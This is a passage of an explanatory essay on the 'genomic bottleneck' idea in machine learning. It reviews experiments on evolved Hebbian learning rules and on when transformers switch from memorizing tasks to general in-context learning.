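Patel objected that evolution, limited to a small amount of DNA, seems to supply an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome involves "miraculous compression" and encodes algorithms for learning during life. But he thought that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds circuits for problem-solving and in-context learning, in which the network improves from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

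Patel compared how much a model stores from its training with how much it stores from its current input. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights amount to about 0.07 bits per training token. While reading a new input, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the current input to working memory.

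The 35-million-fold difference is in storage, not useful information, and much of the 320 kilobytes may be redundant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth as much of this memory as DeepSeek's previous model to read a million tokens.

Karpathy suspected that memorized facts hold language models back by making them rely too much on what they have read. He wanted to find ways to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. This would deliberately impose something like a genomic bottleneck, but the idea that it would help is still a conjecture. DeepSeek's smaller model lost knowledge but kept most of its reasoning ability, which suggests that knowledge and reasoning are partly separable. However, it needed more time to reason as well as the larger model.

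In large language models, in-context learning most resembles a brain learning during its lifetime, and Patel thought models seem most intelligent when they do it. The text used in pretraining far exceeds any model's capacity and contains an immense variety of tasks. Either property could have led training to produce a network that learns from its input. Because internet text has both, pretraining on it does not separate their effects.

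## Networks trained to learn: fewer rules and more tasks

In experiments on small networks, researchers can vary the size of a learner's description and the number of tasks separately. They can also select networks for how well they perform after learning, which Shuvaev and colleagues did not do when they compressed weights. These experiments therefore come closest to testing the third premise, that a learner or planner has a shorter description than an innate repertoire that produces equally good behavior.

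### A learning rule for every connection

A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved a separate rule for every connection in a network. At each step of the network's life, the weight of a connection changes by

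Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

where x is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and y is the activity of the neuron that receives it. The other five numbers make up the rule and stay fixed for life. If x = 0.8, y = 0.5, η = 0.1, A = 1, B = −0.2, C = 0 and D = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.16 + 0.1), or 0.034.

Each network started with random weights and inherited only the rules, so nothing it learned passed to the next generation. The outer loop tried many slightly different sets of rules and moved toward those that earned the most reward. Networks with evolved rules learned to drive a simulated car and to walk on four legs. Unlike networks with fixed weights, they also adapted to leg damage that was absent from training.

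These networks have no bottleneck, because each connection's rule takes five numbers and a fixed connection takes only one. Some of the rules may also encode a fixed policy. If A, B and C are zero, D pushes the weight steadily in one direction whatever the network experiences. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, suspected that having so many rules let each one specialize in its own connection. They predicted that limiting the number of rules would produce networks that adapt better to new conditions.

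To test this, they made connections share rules, ranging from one rule for every 32 connections to one rule for the whole network. The outer loop had to find the rules and assign connections to them, and it failed. On the standard four-legged robot, networks with fixed weights walked an average distance of 1,545 and those with a rule for every connection walked 928, but no network with shared rules averaged more than 3. A different optimization method raised that average to 555.

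Palm and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of the search. A rule is hard to improve before any connections use it, and connections are hard to assign to rules that don't work yet. Their result therefore doesn't show that no short set of rules exists. Their method also didn't shorten the description during training, because it stored a number for every pairing of a connection with a rule. If 12,288 connections share 96 rules, that is about 1.2 million numbers, compared with 61,440 when every connection has its own rule.

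### Merging similar rules

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this problem by starting with a rule for every connection. They repeatedly merged rules that had become similar and then continued evolution with the smaller set. This left 384 rules and reduced the numbers needed to define them from 61,440 to 1,920. They evolved the networks on a standard four-legged robot and tested them on 30 altered bodies, where the networks with merged rules were more robust than those with a rule for every connection.

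This is further evidence that a bottleneck acts as a regularizer. But networks with fixed weights did about as well as the merged rules when trained with random noise added to their inputs, so coping with the altered bodies did not require learning.

Pedersen and Risi also evolved a network with only 1,536 fixed weights, a count similar to the 1,920 numbers that define the learning rules. But a full description of the learner must also specify which rule each connection uses. Choosing one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the choices for 12,288 connections take about 105,000 bits. At 32 bits per number, the rules themselves take another 61,000. The learner's description is therefore about 167,000 bits long, compared with about 49,000 for the fixed network. The learner's could be shorter if the assignments follow a simple pattern.

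### Rules for neurons

In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021) shortened the rules without having to record assignments. They gave the numbers to neurons instead of connections. The network calculates A for each connection by multiplying one of the sending neuron's numbers by one of the receiving neuron's, and it calculates B, C and D the same way. If 64 neurons all connect to one another, a separate A, B, C and D for every connection takes 16,384 numbers, while rules for neurons take 512.

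The networks had to find their way through randomly generated mazes. An agent could see only the cells immediately around it. It had eight attempts of up to 200 steps at each maze, and could use what it learned in early attempts to find the goal faster in later ones. The outer loop tested 360 genomes on 12 mazes per generation for at least 15,000 generations, or about 65 million lifetimes.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also evolved LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. An LSTM's weights stay fixed during its life, so it has to hold everything it learns in the activity of its neurons.

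| Network | Inherited numbers | Values that change during life |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no memory | 5,125 | 0 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 20,805 | 128 |
| LSTM, 16 neurons | 2,133 | 32 |
| Rules for connections, 64 neurons | 20,743 | 5,120 |
| Rules for connections, 16 neurons | 2,119 | 512 |
| Rules for neurons, 64 neurons | 1,347 | 5,120 |
| Rules for neurons, 32 neurons | 707 | 1,536 |

With 64 neurons, the rules for neurons did better than the longer set of rules for connections, although the longer set can express everything the shorter one can. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer set was harder to search, or that it overfitted the training mazes. The 64-neuron LSTM was slightly better in the smallest mazes, nine cells wide, but worse in mazes 15 and 21 cells wide. It started well and stopped improving by about the third attempt. The networks with Hebbian rules started badly,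 but in the largest mazes the best of them were still improving at the end of their lifetimes.

Inheriting fewer numbers helped only up to a point. The network with 707 inherited numbers did much worse than the one with 1,347. A network with eight neurons and 809 inherited numbers also did much worse than the 16-neuron version.

The network with fixed weights and no memory is the closest here to an innate repertoire. Scores could range from −2 for wandering until time ran out to about 0.9 for a perfect route through a small maze. Its best attempt averaged −0.86, while random movement averaged −1.31. Adding the previous move and reward to the network's inputs raised its score to 0.48, perhaps because an agent can follow a wall if it has a record of which way it was heading. Both versions did so badly that Wang and colleagues left them out of their main charts, yet each had about four times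 as many inherited numbers as the best learner.

Of the results in these experiments, this one best supports the third premise, but the test favored networks that could learn. Every maze was new, so no inherited list of routes could have helped, and the fixed networks could not remember where they had been.

The two 16-neuron networks have nearly equal numbers of inherited parameters, but both can learn, so the comparison is only between two ways of storing what a network has learned. None of these experiments compared fixed weights with a learning rule of the same size in bits.

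### From memorized tasks to a general method

Other researchers varied the number of tasks instead of the size of the description. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) created thousands of tasks from the MNIST handwritten digits. For each task, they replaced every pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels and shuffled the ten labels. Given a series of labeled images from one task, a transformer had to predict the label of the next image. Its weights stayed fixed in the tests, so any improvement came from in-context learning.

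The transformer's behavior changed as the number of training tasks increased:

- With few tasks, it memorized them. It answered correctly from the first image and did not improve with more examples.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which of the memorized tasks it was facing. It improved within a series, but only on tasks from training.
- With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on tasks it had never met.

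The general method also worked on other kinds of images. After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer labeled the next image correctly 74% of the time. It was correct 62% of the time on clothing pictures, which it had never seen in training. A network that started from scratch and learned from the same 99 examples by gradient descent reached 70% on digits and 51% on clothing.

The transformer switched from memorizing tasks to a general learning method only when it was large and had many tasks to train on. A learning procedure takes up parameters, as memorized tasks do, and a small network may not have room for one. An ordinary classifier that saw only one image at a time never switched, and the number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its number of parameters.

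Working memory mattered more than the number of parameters, so a learner can have a short description but still needs room to store what it learns. Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network and found that those with equally large memories learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different. Transformers have a lot of memory because they keep a record of every example in the series. An LSTM has to fit all the examples into a fixed number of values, and the one in their main comparison reached only 25% on new digit tasks. The maze results fit this pattern, since the networks that could store information in thousands of connections did best in large mazes.

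Adding tasks also made training harder. The transformer could train for about 35,000 steps with almost no progress before its performance suddenly improved. More tasks made this plateau longer, and with too many the network was still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. The plateau disappeared when the researchers kept the labels unshuffled in part of each training batch. The network first memorized this easy part and then learned the general method, so some memorization seems to help a learner develop.

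### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough to calculate the ideal answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example gives the network eight input numbers, and the correct output is the sum of each input multiplied by the matching hidden number, plus random noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts the output for each new input.

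A network trained on M tasks could use either of two strategies. The memorizing strategy stores all M lists and checks how well each one fits the examples so far. It then takes a weighted average of the lists, where the weight of list i is proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the list's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general strategy, ridge regression, estimates the hidden list from the examples alone:

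w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The memorizing strategy takes more bits to describe with every added task, while the description of ridge regression stays the same length. It is the third premise in miniature.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more examples of each task without adding tasks. This made it more like a memorizer below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have given more accurate predictions on the training tasks.

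For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Training it four times as long did not move the threshold, so the threshold probably did not arise just because larger sets of tasks take longer to memorize.

### Storage, variety or brevity

There are three possible reasons for the switch. The network may have too few parameters to store the tasks. There may be too many tasks for any memory to hold. Or training may favor the shorter method even when there is room for the longer one.

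An unlimited supply of tasks is enough to produce a learner. When every series comes from a new task, memorizing old tasks doesn't help, and Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained this way approached ridge regression. But the switch from memorizing to learning happened long before memorizing became impossible. The lists for 32,768 tasks contain about 262,000 numbers, which fit in roughly one megabyte.

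The evidence on whether the network's own storage sets the threshold is mixed. By the usual formula for this design, the larger transformer has about 1.6 million parameters and the smaller one about 200,000. The larger one thus has about eight times as many parameters, and its threshold is about eight times as high, as expected if storage were the limit. Adding layers or width to the smaller transformer also raised its threshold, but widening the larger one made no difference.

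Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let the larger transformer hold about 5.7 million bits. The noise makes great precision pointless, so six bits for each hidden number might be enough. By this rough estimate, the 32,768 lists would take about 1.6 million bits, which should fit. But the transformer would also have to compare the examples with all the lists in a single pass through eight layers, so it might run out of computation before storage.

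Longer lists give another reason to doubt that storage sets the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues lengthened the lists from eight numbers to 32, the threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to roughly 65,000, so the tasks at the threshold contained 16 times as many numbers in total. The largest transformer in these tests had only about six times as many parameters as the one with eight layers.

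Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was memorizing the tasks imprecisely. They blurred the lists in the memorizing strategy by the amount that gave the best results on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. So it was doing something more sophisticated than recalling the tasks vaguely, although a shortage of storage could still be why it used a more sophisticated method.

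A preference for simple solutions explains more of the results. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the number of tasks the transformer needed before it switched, without removing any parameters. Larger penalties reduced that number further but also made the transformer's predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training favors simple solutions even without weight decay. The evidence is not conclusive, because small weights may also hold less information.

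The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the two separately in 480 networks, each trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks, and measured the range of the tasks as an angle. Networks trained on too few tasks only memorized them. With enough tasks from a narrow range, networks could learn new tasks inside that range but not outside it. Once the range reached about 120 degrees, they could also learn tasks pointing in almost the opposite direction. Widening the range doesn't add tasks to store, so limited storage can't easily explain this last change.

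Two mathematical studies of simplified networks find that more varied training helps with new tasks. Like Raventós and colleagues, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that networks need more tasks when each task has more dimensions. It also finds that longer series of examples strengthen the benefit of variety. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares how two kinds of learner respond to more training tasks. One improved on new tasks but got worse on the old ones, as if it were no longer storing them. The other, which learns its own features, mainly improved on new tasks.

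### Learners that fade

In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) trained networks on images whose labels never changed, and always included an example of the right class in the input. A network could therefore either copy the label from the example or memorize it. Networks first learned to use the example, but later switched to a hybrid strategy that used labels memorized in their weights and limited the choice to labels in the input.

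The two strategies shared some circuitry, so progress on the hybrid helped in-context learning appear, but they also competed, and the hybrid eventually replaced in-context learning. With some kinds of data, the hybrid developed so quickly that in-context learning never appeared. Other networks learned in context for a while, even though they had room to memorize the labels. Lange and Sprekeler's agents kept a fixed habit when learning would not help within a lifetime, but in these networks the strategy depended on the length of training.

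*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose storing 10,000 tasks takes 480,000 bits and a general method takes 30,000. If memorizing predicts better and so saves 0.01 bits per training series, it makes up for its extra length after 45 million series. Until then, the general method gives the better trade-off. With 20,000 tasks, memorizing would need at least 93 million series to make up the difference. Wider networks memorized more in the paper's experiments, so capacity still has some influence.

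This trade-off implies that memorizing should always win eventually, because its advantage in accuracy keeps adding up while its extra length stays the same. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above their threshold, but their training may have been too short. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that even unlimited training would not always lead to memorizing. It trained networks to predict sequences from many random processes and measured how long they took to start memorizing. The time rose steeply as the number of processes approached about 7,000, roughly quadrupling each time the remaining distance halved. The paper extrapolates that a network trained on more processes than this would never start memorizing, though no experiment can run long enough to confirm it.

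The evidence favors a bias toward short solutions as the main reason for the switch. The network's capacity affects how many tasks the switch takes, and the length of training affects whether it lasts.

### Learning without a narrow channel

These transformers became learners without a small genome, so a bottleneck is not necessary, though it may help. Kirsch and colleagues compared their transformer with VSML, an earlier design that reuses the same parameters throughout the network. VSML reached 79% on new digit tasks and 68% on clothing, against the transformer's 74% and 62%. Sharing parameters gave VSML a modest advantage, which the transformer largely made up for by training on a wide variety of tasks.

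It is less clear whether these learners are mesa-optimizers. Ridge regression finds the list of numbers that best balances fitting the examples against keeping the numbers small, but a network can calculate that list without searching through alternatives. Other researchers have worked out weights that would let a transformer run gradient descent on the examples in its input. Raventós and colleagues caution that more experiments are needed to show whether trained transformers do this.

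The results are also hard to apply to language models. In these experiments the researchers defined the tasks and knew how many there were. There is no agreed way to divide internet text into tasks, so we can't yet tell how far above or below such a threshold a language model's training is.
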